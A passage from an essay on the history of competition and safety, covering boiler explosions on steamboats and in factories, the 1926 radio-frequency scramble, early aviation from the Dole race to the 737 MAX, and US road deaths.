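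These numbers are rough. An inspector put the death toll from the 1852 explosion of the *Prairie State* at eight, while another count is above 110. Many accounts give no cause, so some explosions during races must be missing from the numbers. Other accounts probably describe races that never happened, since newspapers alleged racing far more often than anybody proved it.

Some of the 41 boilers would have burst even without a race. Defenders of racing argued that crews were more alert during a race, and that a boiler that burst under the strain would have burst a few days or weeks later anyway. The second argument has some merit for corroded boilers, but enough pressure will burst a sound one too. Even if all the documented cases are blamed on racing, literal races explain only a minority of the deaths.

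### Minutes saved at the landing

Most explosions happened at or near a dock, when the boat was hardly moving. A steamboat that stopped for passengers or freight usually kept its fires burning, because letting the steam die down and raising it again would have taken time. But on the early boats, the main engine drove the pump that fed water to the boilers, so when the engine stopped, the pump stopped too, while the fire kept boiling water away. The water level could fall below the flues during an ordinary stop.

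One commercial reason for the hurry was that the first boat to reach the next landing usually got the passengers and cargo waiting there. A captain who damped his fires at every stop would have lost that business to one who didn't. But a monopolist would also have wanted its boats to make more trips, so some of the danger at the docks would have remained without competition. No surviving data separate the effect of trying to beat rivals from the effect of wanting more trips.

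The remedy was a separate pump, which rivermen called the "doctor" because it cured boilers' ills. It fed the boilers even when the boat was stopped, so a captain could keep up steam without running short of water. Many owners had adopted it before the law of 1852 required an adequate water supply.

Owners also saved money on hiring. Some engineers had trained for only three months, and skilled ones were scarce because the fleet grew so fast. Some steamboat owners pressed for federal licensing of engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that they may have wanted to escape a prisoner's dilemma, in which each owner was tempted to hire cheap, unqualified men. If so, they were asking for a common limit that none of them could impose alone. They may also have hoped to pass the cost of training to somebody else. Other owners, including the shipping magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt, fought the law.

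Competition put more boilers into service before anyone understood them, but it is a poor explanation for the deaths. Nobody on the river knew why boilers exploded, so people would have died in any market. Many engineers believed that water in a boiler could split into hydrogen and oxygen and then explode. Between 1831 and 1836, a team at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia used federal money to test this theory, partly by blowing up boilers in a quarry, and proved it wrong. Only 500 copies of the institute's separate report were printed, and confusion about the causes lasted for another decade. Langlois and colleagues think that government research may have done more for safety than the explicit rules.

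### Factory boilers in Britain and America

The federal law covered only steamboats, and it exempted ferries and tugs. Private inspectors were checking factory boilers long before government inspectors were.

Boilers on land in Britain killed three people in the first decade of the nineteenth century, 209 in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s, according to figures in Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. The early counts are certainly too low. But from about 1840 to 1869 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines, so the risk per unit of use was probably rising, unlike on the American rivers. Workers put bricks on safety valves to raise the pressure, and a factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of people.

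In 1854 the engineer William Fairbairn began recruiting Manchester manufacturers for an association that would inspect its members' boilers, and he formally founded it in January 1855. Firms paid a £2 entry fee and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. Fairbairn wanted both to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

The scheme had no penalty for running a dangerous boiler and at first paid no compensation when one burst. Insurance companies soon offered both inspection and cover, and the association lost so much business that it had to offer a financial guarantee in 1864. Insurers had a good reason to inspect because they had money at stake, but Bartrip shows that competition could weaken that reason. Many owners bought a token policy of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection, and insurers with so little to lose sometimes didn't bother to inspect.

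The greater weakness was that inspection was voluntary. In 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers, less than a fifth of the total on the most generous estimate, and witnesses told Parliament that the firms which paid for inspection were already the careful ones. Owners disliked stopping production for an examination. If a boiler failed inspection, the insurer could only refuse to renew the policy, and some owners kept using boilers that an insurer had rejected.

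The state was slow to intervene. In the 1860s the Home Office and the Board of Trade each argued that boilers were the other's responsibility. Members of Parliament introduced bills for compulsory inspection in 1869 and 1870 but withdrew both. Bartrip thinks lobbying by the private inspection companies probably defeated the first. A parliamentary committee then studied the matter and rejected compulsory inspection. Its chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 provided only for inquiries after an explosion.

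Deaths still fell, from 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 a year in 1881–1885, even as boiler use grew rapidly. Bartrip lists several possible reasons, including the switch from wrought iron to steel, better riveting, private inspection and an 1880 law that made employers liable for more injuries, but he cannot separate their effects. The fall came while manufacturers competed and without compulsory inspection, but only after deaths had risen for decades.

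American manufacturers could buy boiler inspections with insurance starting in 1866, when the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened. A year earlier, the steamboat *Sultana* had exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people, despite the federal inspection service. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an insurance paper from about 1916, reports that boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspections. In 1915 inspectors found 1,489 overloaded safety valves and 412 cases of low water, the same faults that had destroyed steamboats eighty years before. About a tenth of the nearly 1.7 million defects they found in ten years were dangerous. Some of those would surely have led to explosions, but Fitch doesn't compare insured boilers with uninsured ones.

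Insurance did not solve the national problem, because it was also voluntary. Hartford's records, printed in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, list 170 boiler explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people. Only 15 of the explosions were on steamboats and other vessels, while 47 were in sawmills and other woodworking plants. Leveson reports for IEEE PSES that the annual U.S. death toll had reached 383 by 1905, compared with 14 in Britain.

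The United States had about twice as many people as Britain, so population does not explain a gap that wide. Nobody has compared the number of boilers, and one explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, accounted for 58 of the American deaths. Fitch blamed a national spirit of "hustle" and much faster industrial growth. That is an insurer's impression, but one would expect competition to produce this kind of haste. But British factories also competed hard, so competition alone cannot explain the difference.

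The disaster at Brockton caused a public outcry. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had published a code for testing boilers in 1884, as Design World notes, and its efforts eventually led to uniform boiler codes. Where the authorities enforced a shared code, manufacturers could no longer gain an advantage by building cheaper, weaker boilers. Locomotives provide some early evidence that such rules helped. A few years before Fitch wrote, a federal commission had begun to control the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers, and Fitch saw a noticeable decrease in explosions.

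By then boilers had almost certainly passed the threshold for mass harm in the United States. If they killed between 259 and 383 people every year from 1880 to 1905, they killed about 6,700 to 10,000 people in that period. Adding Hunter's 3,270 steamboat deaths brings the lower figure to about 10,000, which excludes the injured and anyone killed between 1849 and 1879.

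## Was the scramble for radio frequencies a disaster?

The owner of a neglected boiler might run it for years before it burst, but radio stations that ignored each other spoiled each other's programmes at once. A transmitter sends out a steady wave, called a carrier, and listeners tune their receivers to its frequency. Engineers in the 1920s measured frequency in kilocycles, or thousands of waves per second, which engineers now call kilohertz. When two carriers reach the same receiver, they combine to make a tone whose frequency is the difference between theirs:

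$$f_{\text{tone}} = |f_1 - f_2|.$$

Stations at 1,000 and 1,002 kilocycles produce a whistle of 2,000 cycles per second that runs through both programmes. Stations 10 kilocycles apart produce a tone too high for most receivers of the time to reproduce well. The Federal Radio Commission (1927), which Congress created to bring order to American broadcasting, kept the 10-kilocycle spacing between channels. It wanted 50 kilocycles between stations in the same city, where the signals were strongest. Whistles also carried much farther than programmes, because a distant station's carrier wave can disturb another station even when it is too weak to bring in speech.

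### Rival systems at sea

The earliest fight over radio was about whether ships and stations with different companies' equipment could exchange messages. Guglielmo Marconi's British company equipped ships and coast stations from about 1900, and its operators refused to exchange messages with ships that used a rival's equipment, except in emergencies. The refusal made commercial sense because a shipowner who bought a German set could not reach Marconi's stations. The largest network would therefore attract most of the new customers, and its owner might well have won the race for good.

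Germany called a conference in Berlin in 1903 to prevent that. The head of its delegation attacked the Marconi Company's restrictive practices, according to an extract from George Codding's history published by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Germany also had a military motive. Britain already controlled most undersea telegraph cables, as the modern introduction to Waterbury's *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (1903) explains, and a British radio monopoly would have added to that power.

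Britain and Italy led the opposition to draft rules that required a coast station to accept messages from any ship, whatever system it used. The other seven delegations, listed in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963), backed the rules. According to the ITU, 29 states met in Berlin again in 1906 and signed a convention that made this exchange compulsory. Governments had agreed on a common limit within about ten years of the company's founding, for reasons of trade and power rather than in response to a disaster.

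The convention did not settle who had to listen, or when. On the night of 14 April 1912 the liner *Titanic* struck an iceberg in the North Atlantic, and about 1,500 people died. Another ship, the *Californian*, had stopped nearby because of ice. Its only radio operator had tried to warn the *Titanic* that evening. His loud signal interrupted the *Titanic*'s operator, who was exchanging messages with a coast station and told him to keep quiet. The *Californian*'s operator went to bed shortly before the collision and missed the distress calls. The *Carpathia*, about 58 miles away, heard them and rescued some 700 people.

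Historians still dispute how far away the *Californian* was and how many people it could have saved. A rule requiring ships to keep a radio watch all night would at least have given it the chance. That chance was lost for lack of coordination, but competition had little to do with it, since the radio operators on the *Californian* and the *Titanic* all worked for Marconi. Without radio, the *Carpathia* would not have come to the rescue.

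Congress was already considering radio bills, and the sinking made it act sooner. One law of 1912 required large passenger ships to keep a constant radio watch. The Radio Act of the same year required a federal licence for every transmitter and gave priority to distress calls. The Navy and many newspapers blamed amateurs for jamming messages after the sinking, and the act confined amateurs to short wavelengths that experts thought nearly useless.

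Radio proved useful again in 1913, when the liner *Volturno* caught fire in the Atlantic. Baker (1971), in *A History of the Marconi Company*, credits wireless with the rescue of most of its passengers. Baker worked for the company, but a burning ship probably had no other way to call for help beyond the horizon. No one has counted the deaths caused by the rivalry between systems before 1906, but the exception for emergencies probably kept the number small.

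### How American broadcasting lost its rules

The Radio Act of 1912 came before broadcasting and did not provide for it. Westinghouse, which wanted to sell receivers, began regular broadcasts in Pittsburgh in November 1920, and hundreds of other stations soon followed. Hazlett (1990), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, notes that the Department of Commerce at first put nearly all of them on a single frequency, so the government caused some of the early interference. In 1923 the department opened about 70 channels.

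Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, gave each station a frequency and tried to stop issuing licences when the channels were full. His legal authority was doubtful. In 1923 an appeals court ruled that he could not refuse a licence, although he could still choose the frequency and hours. He delayed new applications instead, and newcomers bought existing stations. Many stations shared a channel by agreeing on their hours. Chicago's stations went silent one night a week so that listeners could hear distant ones. The arrangement worked well enough that members of Congress told Hoover there was no need for a new law.

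Hoover's system of assigning frequencies collapsed in 1926. Zenith's Chicago station had moved to a frequency he had not assigned to it, and in April a federal court ruled that the law gave him no power to stop it. On 8 July the acting Attorney General, William Donovan, agreed. The Federal Judicial Center explains that broadcasters were then free to ignore the frequencies, power limits and hours on their licences. Hoover still had to license anyone who qualified.

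Orestes Caldwell, one of the new radio commissioners, described what followed in a 1927 speech. About 250 new stations went on the air, and some older ones raised their power five- to tenfold. In some cities, stations operated only 2 kilocycles apart. Caldwell said a listener might suppose he had "a peanut roaster with assorted whistles". The counts in the Federal Radio Commission's first report support his account, though he had reason to exaggerate because he was defending the agency that had to fix the problem. In early 1927, 129 stations were broadcasting between the authorised channels, and 41 were on or too close to the six channels reserved for Canada.

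Damage to its own programmes did not deter a station from squeezing in between two channels, because other stations bore much of the harm. The move impaired reception of three stations, its own and one on each side. If the three had similar audiences, the owner bore about a third of the harm. A newcomer had even less reason to hold back, because a poor frequency was better than none.

In February 1927 Congress passed the Radio Act, which created a five-member commission that could grant or refuse licences according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Penalties took effect on 24 April, nine and a half months after Donovan's opinion. The commission cleared the Canadian channels, moved the 129 stations back onto authorised ones, and in June gave almost every station a new assignment.

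The number of stations changed much less than one might expect:

| Date | Broadcasting stations |
|---|---|
| End of 1921 | 28 |
| End of 1922 | 576 |
| End of 1923 | 527 |
| March 1927 | 732 |
| July 1927 | 698 |
| June 1928 | 696 |

In March 1927 there were about eight stations for each of the 89 channels. The Federal Radio Commission believed interference would not end unless at least 400 stations closed, which would have left fewer than four per channel, but it did not dare to close so many. In its second report (Federal Radio Commission, 1928), the commission admitted that the June reassignment had helped the big cities but that whistles were still ruining reception in rural areas.

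The Federal Radio Commission let each station drift by up to half a kilocycle, so two stations on the same channel could be a full kilocycle apart and produce a loud whistle wherever both carriers reached. Stations that followed the rules could therefore still spoil each other's programmes if they broadcast at the same time. In November 1927 the commission began removing such overlaps from a band of channels, and in 1928 it ordered 164 stations to justify their licences, 62 of which closed.

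### What the crowding cost

The breakdown of 1926 shows the effect of coordination more clearly than the steamboat laws do, because the rules vanished suddenly while the equipment and the rivals stayed the same. Stations that kept to their channels in June were jumping between them in August. Nobody measured interference month by month. Hoover's refusals had also built up a queue of applicants who all rushed in together, so the market might have filled more gradually if it had never had his rules. But it is hard to attribute the sudden change to anything except the loss of those rules.

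The harm was mild. The commission described spoiled programmes, angry letters and a quarrel with Canada. It judged marine radio less urgent than the confusion in broadcasting. Ships sent distress calls on about 500 kilocycles, below the broadcasting band, which started at 550. Where the two services did interfere, the ships often disturbed the broadcasts rather than the reverse. One complaint that a government official found in 3,000 letters and telegrams was that telegraph signals, some from foreign ships, were ruining reception in many places. There is no sign that the scramble for broadcasting frequencies killed ten people in one accident, let alone 10,000 in total, so it was not a disaster by the thresholds used for boilers.

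Lost service is harder to value. Millions of listeners had poor reception for most of a year, and many rural listeners had it for longer. Yet investors did not behave as if the industry were ruined. In September 1926, during the confusion, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) bought the New York station WEAF for 1 million dollars, of which 800,000 was for its clear frequency and 200,000 for the equipment. RCA is unlikely to have paid that much if it had expected others to remain free to broadcast on that frequency indefinitely.

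### Did radio need a regulator?

In the standard account, the crowding proved that radio needed a government agency. The best-known statement of this view is the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), in which Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the spectrum was too small for everybody who wanted to use it and compared radio regulation to traffic control.

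The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that the trouble in 1926 came from the lack of property rights in frequencies, not from private enterprise. Almost everything people want is scarce, he pointed out, and governments do not usually choose who gets it. If one person tried to grow wheat in a field while another tried to park cars there, the result would also be chaos. The usual solution is to give somebody an exclusive right to the field and let others offer to buy it. Coase proposed doing the same with frequencies, starting with an auction.

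Hazlett accepts Coase's economics but disputes his account of why lawmakers passed the Radio Act. Coase assumed that they made an honest mistake because they never seriously considered property rights. Hazlett argues that they understood such rights well and passed the act to prevent them.

The main evidence is a case in an Illinois state court, *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*. The *Chicago Tribune*'s station, WGN, had built up an audience at 990 kilocycles. In September 1926 another local station moved to within 40 kilocycles of it. The *Tribune* sued and had a temporary injunction by October. In November Judge Francis Wilson upheld it and told the other station to stay at least 50 kilocycles away. Wilson reasoned that the first station to use a frequency had the better claim to it. He compared a known frequency to a trade name, which belongs to the business that made it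 familiar to the public, and also drew on the law of water rights.

Other stations began filing similar suits. On 8 December, three weeks after Wilson's decision, Congress passed a resolution that made broadcasters waive any claim to own a frequency. Hazlett takes the speed as a sign that politicians feared losing control over who could broadcast. The new commission then adopted the same 50-kilocycle spacing within cities that the judge had ordered, so the court had arrived at a workable technical rule without the commission's help.

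Hazlett also suggests that Hoover let the confusion grow to get a law passed. Hoover did not appeal the Zenith ruling, and he called no radio conference in 1926, although he had held one in each of the previous four years and most broadcasters wanted a voluntary arrangement. This evidence is circumstantial, but if Hazlett is right, a political tactic caused some of the loss of service, and a purely voluntary truce might have shortened the crisis.

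The Act favoured established broadcasters. They kept their frequencies without paying for them, and the commission protected them from more competition by refusing to widen the broadcasting band. The commission said a wider band would inconvenience listeners, presumably because they would have needed new receivers. Hazlett replies that listeners could still have heard the old stations on their old sets, so a wider band would only have added to their choices. According to Essential Scholars' *Essential Ronald Coase* (2023), incumbents opposed new uses of the spectrum for decades, and regulators rarely approved them. The United States did not auction licences until 1994.

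Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, give the most substantial reply to Hazlett. They agree that many lawmakers knew about property rights, but argue that they rejected them for a respectable reason, the fear that a few owners would control political speech. Representative Luther Johnson told the House in 1926 that a trust that bought every newspaper would soon face new ones, but that a trust that bought most of the powerful stations could shut everybody else out. Moss and Fein compare frequencies to votes. A market in votes would end any shortage of them, yet few people would call the result democratic. They also point out that the Act barred foreigners from holding licences. That reduced the number of possible buyers for a station, which is odd if the Act was a bargain meant to enrich station owners.

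In a sequel to the 1990 article, Hazlett (2014) answers that Congress re-enacted the whole law in 1934, after seven years of watching how the commission used it. By then the commission had favoured large commercial stations, and the number of educational stations had fallen from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933. If Congress had wanted many independent voices, it would probably have objected. The re-enactment is good evidence that lawmakers found the results tolerable, but weaker evidence about their motives in 1927, since legislatures often keep laws that have disappointed the people who wrote them. Johnson's fear and the broadcasters' self-interest could both have won votes for the 1927 bill.

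The *Oak Leaves* case gives Hazlett's argument only limited support. It was one trial court's ruling on two stations in the same area, and Hazlett concedes that it could not settle the question for the whole country. Whistles on a shared channel could involve half a dozen stations in as many states, each of which might have had to sue the others, and no Illinois judge could have cleared the channels reserved for Canada. Higher courts might eventually have solved these problems, but Congress intervened before they had the chance.

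The choice between Coase's auction and Frankfurter's regulator matters less for the question of racing than it did to the broadcasters. A court-enforced property right is also a form of coordination, because it holds rivals to a common limit. Neither side thinks that stations could have kept choosing their own frequencies with nobody able to stop them.

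## How did early aviation become safe while companies and nations competed?

Herbert Hoover lost control of the radio stations in 1926, but he had more success regulating aircraft. Americans had been flying aeroplanes for more than twenty years with almost no safety rules when Congress passed the Air Commerce Act that May. Many of the companies it would regulate had asked for it.

Early aviators competed for prizes and records. In the first air race, held in France in 1909, two of the four entrants started and neither finished, according to HistoryNet. Air & Space's *After Thomas Selfridge* recounts that Léon Delagrange, who had set several speed and distance records, died in January 1910 when his monoplane's wings folded in a steep turn. The Saturday Evening Post's *A Pilot Reflects, Then Grounds Himself* reprints a 1911 count of 102 deaths in America and Europe since 1908, 64 of them in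 the first ten months of 1911. When the exhibition flyer Eugene Ely died, people besieged his employer for the job, though most had never been near an aeroplane.

A cable from Paris, printed in the Dominion's *Figures of Flight* (1914) and the Taranaki Daily News' *Aerial Navigation* (1914), gives one man's estimates of miles flown and deaths. The last column is calculated from those estimates.

| Year | Miles flown | Deaths | Deaths per million miles |
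|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1909 | 27,500 | 3 | 109 |
| 1910 | 600,000 | 29 | 48 |
| 1911 | 2,312,000 | 78 | 34 |
| 1912 | 12,500,000 | 140 | 11 |

The death counts are close to those in The New York Times' *Aeroplane Victims Now Number 100* (1911). The mileages are less reliable. The French Aero Club's figure for 1912, one fatal accident per 92,000 miles in France, agrees with the table, but its figure for 1911 implies about half the table's risk. The club was trying to show that people exaggerated the danger.

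On these numbers, deaths rose almost fiftyfold between 1909 and 1912 while the risk per mile fell by 90%, the same pattern as on the steamboats. If each aircraft carried one person, the 1912 death rate per mile was still nearly twenty times the rate at which boiler explosions killed steamboat travellers in 1825. Hardly any crash could have counted as a local disaster, because few aeroplanes could carry ten people.

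The British aviator Claude Grahame-White thought that many of the deaths were avoidable. In a passage quoted in *Accidents and their Cause*, he said that the first pilots had done the drudgery of pioneer work and checked everything before they took off, but that later pilots bought ready-made machines and often skipped the checks.

### Flying the mail without a rival

The United States Post Office ran an airmail service from 1918 to 1927 with no competing airline, yet its pilots called themselves the "Suicide Club". Smithsonian magazine's *Delivering the Mail Was Once One of the Riskiest Jobs in America* reports that 32 of roughly 230 pilots died in crashes, and other counts are as high as 35.

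Much of the danger in early airmail came from pressure to fly on schedule. Otto Praeger, the official in charge, had never been in an aeroplane and judged the weather by what he could see from Washington. According to Nancy Pope, a postal historian quoted in Atlas Obscura's *The Pilots Who Risked Their Lives to Deliver the Mail*, the order to the airfields was "Keep to the schedule!" The pilots went on strike in 1919 and won a rule that local managers who were themselves pilots would decide whether the weather was fit for flying.

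Deaths continued after the strike. Fifteen people died in 1920, as the service pushed west with converted wartime bombers. That was about 14 to 27 deaths per million miles, depending on whether the mileage records follow the calendar year or the government's fiscal year. But the service then completed a full year and 1.75 million miles without a fatal accident, as New Zealand Herald's *Air Mail Service* (1922) reported. In 1925 it flew 2.52 million miles, a third of them at night, with one fatal accident, according to *Transportation and communication in the United States 1925*. One year with so few accidents is a noisy measure, but the risk had clearly fallen by well over 90%.

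The Post Office achieved this before any federal aviation law existed. It had moved the cockpit of its main aircraft from a position where a crash trapped the pilot between the engine and the mail, and it had lit the route across the plains with 289 beacons and dozens of emergency landing fields. The airmail is therefore evidence for both sides of the argument about racing. Under pressure to impress Congress, the Post Office killed its pilots much as a racing firm might have, even though it was a monopoly. But being a monopoly also let it later spend public money on safety without losing business to competitors.

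### Why the industry asked for rules

Private flying had no such paymaster. After the First World War, pilots known as barnstormers or gypsies bought surplus military trainers for a few hundred dollars and flew from town to town selling rides and stunts. Established companies ran half of the 1,200 civilian aeroplanes operating in the United States in 1922. Time reported that those companies had 12 accidents that year and the gypsies had 122. The figures come from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, which represented manufacturers and disliked the gypsies, and they are not adjusted for miles flown, but these weaknesses probably don't account for a tenfold gap. In 1923 barnstorming accidents killed 85 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

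These crashes hurt companies that had nothing to do with them. Van der Linden (2002) explains in *Airlines and Air Mail* that the public saw flying as a pastime for thrill-seekers, and that investors would not put money into an airline while anyone could fly any aircraft. A careful manufacturer could not fix that alone, since passengers had no easy way to tell its aircraft from neglected ones. In 1921 executives began lobbying Congress for safety rules, though not for control of fares or routes. Hoover called aviation "the only industry that favors having itself regulated by the government". Lee (1984) points out in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926* that Hoover knew this was hyperbole.

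The companies also wanted public money. The federal government had long lit and charted routes for shipping and inspected steamboats. Hoover proposed that it light and chart the airways too, and nearly everyone in the business agreed that beacons were not a subsidy.

Although the industry favoured it, the law took five years to pass. Southern defenders of states' rights defeated the first bill, and later ones failed too. Meanwhile, the Post Office imposed some rules as a customer. When it began giving routes to private contractors under a 1925 law, it required a certificate of airworthiness for each pilot and aircraft, and contractors who ignored the rules could lose their contracts.

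The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the Department of Commerce responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, investigating accidents and running the airways. The first regulations followed on 31 December. They set air traffic rules and covered all aircraft engaged in interstate or foreign commerce and the mechanics who repaired them, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. Owners and pilots had until 1 May 1927 to apply for licences or face a $500 fine.

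The new rules drastically restricted barnstorming, because few of the old trainers could meet the standards and some stunts became illegal. Their effect on the accident rate is much harder to establish, because there is no reliable count of the miles barnstormers flew and the airmail had already become far safer. The new regulator also kept its accident findings secret at first. Johnson's study of the 1931 airliner crash that killed the football coach Knute Rockne describes how pressure from the press ended that policy.

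### The Dole race

The new inspectors faced their first major air race within months. In May 1927 Charles Lindbergh flew from New York to Paris and won a $25,000 prize that six people had already died trying to win. James Dole, a canned-pineapple magnate, promptly offered $25,000 to the winner of a race that August from the American mainland to Hawaii, and $10,000 to the runner-up.

Two Army officers made the crossing in June, in a three-engined aircraft with an expert navigator. Two civilians followed, but ran out of fuel and came down in trees on Molokai. Because the first crossing had already been made, the racers were flying only for money and publicity.

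Three men died before the start, two when they flew into a sea cliff in fog on their way to Oakland and one while testing his aircraft. Eight aircraft set out on 16 August, according to the San Diego Air & Space Museum. Two crashed on the runway or just beyond it, and three turned back with mechanical trouble. One of these, the *Miss Doran*, carried a 22-year-old schoolteacher, Mildred Doran, as a passenger. Her pilot had less than the 200 hours of experience that the organisers required. After mechanics had worked on the engine for hours, she got back in crying, although the navigator urged her to stay behind. They took off last and nobody saw them again. Another aircraft vanished with two men, and two more men disappeared while searching for the missing. Only two crews reached Hawaii, one with four gallons of fuel left.

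The race killed ten people in five aircraft. It does not count as a local disaster by the threshold used for boilers, since no single failure killed ten people, but the harm is unusually easy to attribute to the race. Some of these crews might have tried the crossing anyway. Without a common starting date, though, a crew with a misfiring engine could have waited a week, and nobody would have been searching for lost rivals.

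The race was also partly coordinated. Dole had asked the Department of Commerce to vet the entrants, and its inspectors required life rafts, a certified navigator and 15 per cent more fuel than the trip needed. They disqualified one aircraft for carrying too little fuel and a navigator for getting lost over Oakland. But according to HistoryNet, they did "a lousy job" of enforcing the other rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Pacific Quest Brought Dark Days for Aviation* says the race became known as "an orgy of reckless sacrifice".

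### The Comet and metal fatigue

A quarter of a century later, the race to build a jet airliner was better regulated but involved a danger that few people understood. The British company de Havilland wanted to beat the larger American manufacturers, and its Comet entered service in May 1952, more than six years before their first jet airliner. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board.

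The airline, BOAC, stopped flying its Comets. Engineers could not find the cause, so they made dozens of changes to address every possible cause they could think of, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people.

The cause was metal fatigue. A jet flies high, where the air is thin, so pumps must keep the cabin at a much higher pressure than the air outside. Each flight stretches the metal skin and then relaxes it. A load far too small to break the metal in one flight can start a crack if it recurs often enough, usually at a hole or sharp corner, where stress concentrates. The crack grows with each flight until the remaining metal gives way and the cabin bursts.

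Government scientists at Farnborough showed that metal fatigue could split a Comet's fuselage by putting one in a tank and pumping water in and out to imitate flights. It split at the corner of a window opening after the equivalent of 3,057 flights. The Comet that crashed near Elba had made 1,290 flights, and the one that crashed near Naples had made 900. De Havilland had also tested for fatigue, and its test cabin had survived more than 16,000 pressure cycles. But its engineers had first loaded that cabin to twice the normal pressure, which stretched the metal at the corners and accidentally made it more resistant to cracking.

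A public inquiry under Lord Cohen published these findings and blamed nobody. Not blaming de Havilland for the design seems fair, since the company had gone beyond what the rules required. The 21 deaths near Naples are harder to excuse. BOAC and the British government wanted to protect their lead in jet travel, and an airline with less to lose might have waited for an explanation of the earlier crash before flying the Comet again.

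De Havilland's rivals gained most from the findings. Boeing and Douglas built their jets with stronger skins and with structures designed to stop cracks from spreading far, and American regulators wrote that principle into their rules. A redesigned Comet opened the first transatlantic jet service in October 1958, but Boeing's larger 707 followed within weeks and took most of the market.

### The 737 MAX

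Competition contributed to the failure of safety regulation on the Boeing 737 MAX, even though regulators had decades of such lessons to draw on. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. The following summer, American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order it in large numbers. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but it chose to put bigger engines on the 737, a 1960s design, because that was faster.

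The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 off Indonesia and in March 2019 in Ethiopia, a false reading made the software push the nose down repeatedly until the crews lost control.

The House Transportation Committee's majority staff traced several decisions to Boeing's competition with Airbus. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a million dollars off each aircraft if regulators required it. Drawing attention to MCAS would have risked that requirement, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. The staff also found that Boeing employees who checked designs on the regulator's behalf felt pressure from their own managers. After the first crash,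 the Federal Aviation Administration let the MAX keep flying, even though it estimated that the fleet might suffer fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the aircraft.

An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was less critical of the system. It concluded in January 2020 that Boeing and the agency had followed the certification process, and that treating the MAX as an all-new design would not have brought closer scrutiny. If so, the process itself was weak. Competition explains the haste and the silence about MCAS better than it explains the failure to compare readings from two sensors. Every 737 already carried two, so comparing them need not have been expensive. That failure looks more like an engineering mistake, though a less hurried company might have caught it.

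### The long-run record

In 1959 about one airline flight in 25,000 from American and Canadian airports ended in a fatal crash. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, put the recent odds in the United States and European Union at 1 in 29 million, an improvement of more than a thousandfold. Starting in 1959 makes the improvement look larger, because jets were new to American airlines that year. The paper credits regulation, but better engines, radar and flight simulators arrived over the same decades as the stricter rules.

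Competition did not stop flying from becoming safer. Until 1978 the American government limited competition between airlines by controlling their fares and routes. Congress then removed those controls but kept the safety rules, and the fatal accident rate kept falling as new airlines entered the market.

Airliner crashes have killed far more than 10,000 people since the 1920s, so aviation has passed the threshold for mass harm, mostly because there has been so much flying. In 2024 the world's airlines had seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights, with 244 deaths on board. More people died in 2025. In January a collision over Washington killed 67 people and ended a run of nearly sixteen years without a major crash by an American passenger airline. In June an Air India crash at Ahmedabad killed 241 of the 242 people on the aircraft.

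## What did competition between carmakers cost in lives?

Road crashes killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024, far more than airline crashes killed worldwide. American road deaths had passed the threshold for mass harm by 1912, exceeded 10,000 a year by 1918, and now total about four million.

The table uses FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), the official series of the Federal Highway Administration.

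| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | 13,253 | 55 | 24.08 |
| 1930 | 31,204 | 206 | 15.12 |
| 1950 | 33,186 | 458 | 7.24 |
| 1961 | 36,285 | 737 | 4.92 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1,260 | 4.41 |
| 1990 | 44,599 | 2,144 | 2.08 |
| 2011 | 32,479 | 2,946 | 1.10 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 3,132 | 1.38 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 |

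Deaths have fallen further since then. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* puts the year's deaths at 36,640. For the first half of 2026, the agency estimates 16,750 deaths, or 1.02 per 100 million miles driven, in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*.

Between 1921 and 1972 the death rate per mile fell by 82 per cent, but Americans drove 23 times as far, so deaths quadrupled. After 1972 the rate fell more slowly, by about 2.5 per cent a year compared with 3.3 per cent before. Deaths declined anyway, because driving grew by about 2 per cent a year, down from about 6 per cent.

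Competition probably added to the death toll mainly by making people drive more. Ford and its rivals cut prices until ordinary families could afford a car, and the number of vehicles on American roads rose from 198,000 in 1908 to 20 million in 1925. Most buyers were glad to have their cars, but the pedestrians they hit got no benefit from them.

### Did safety sell?

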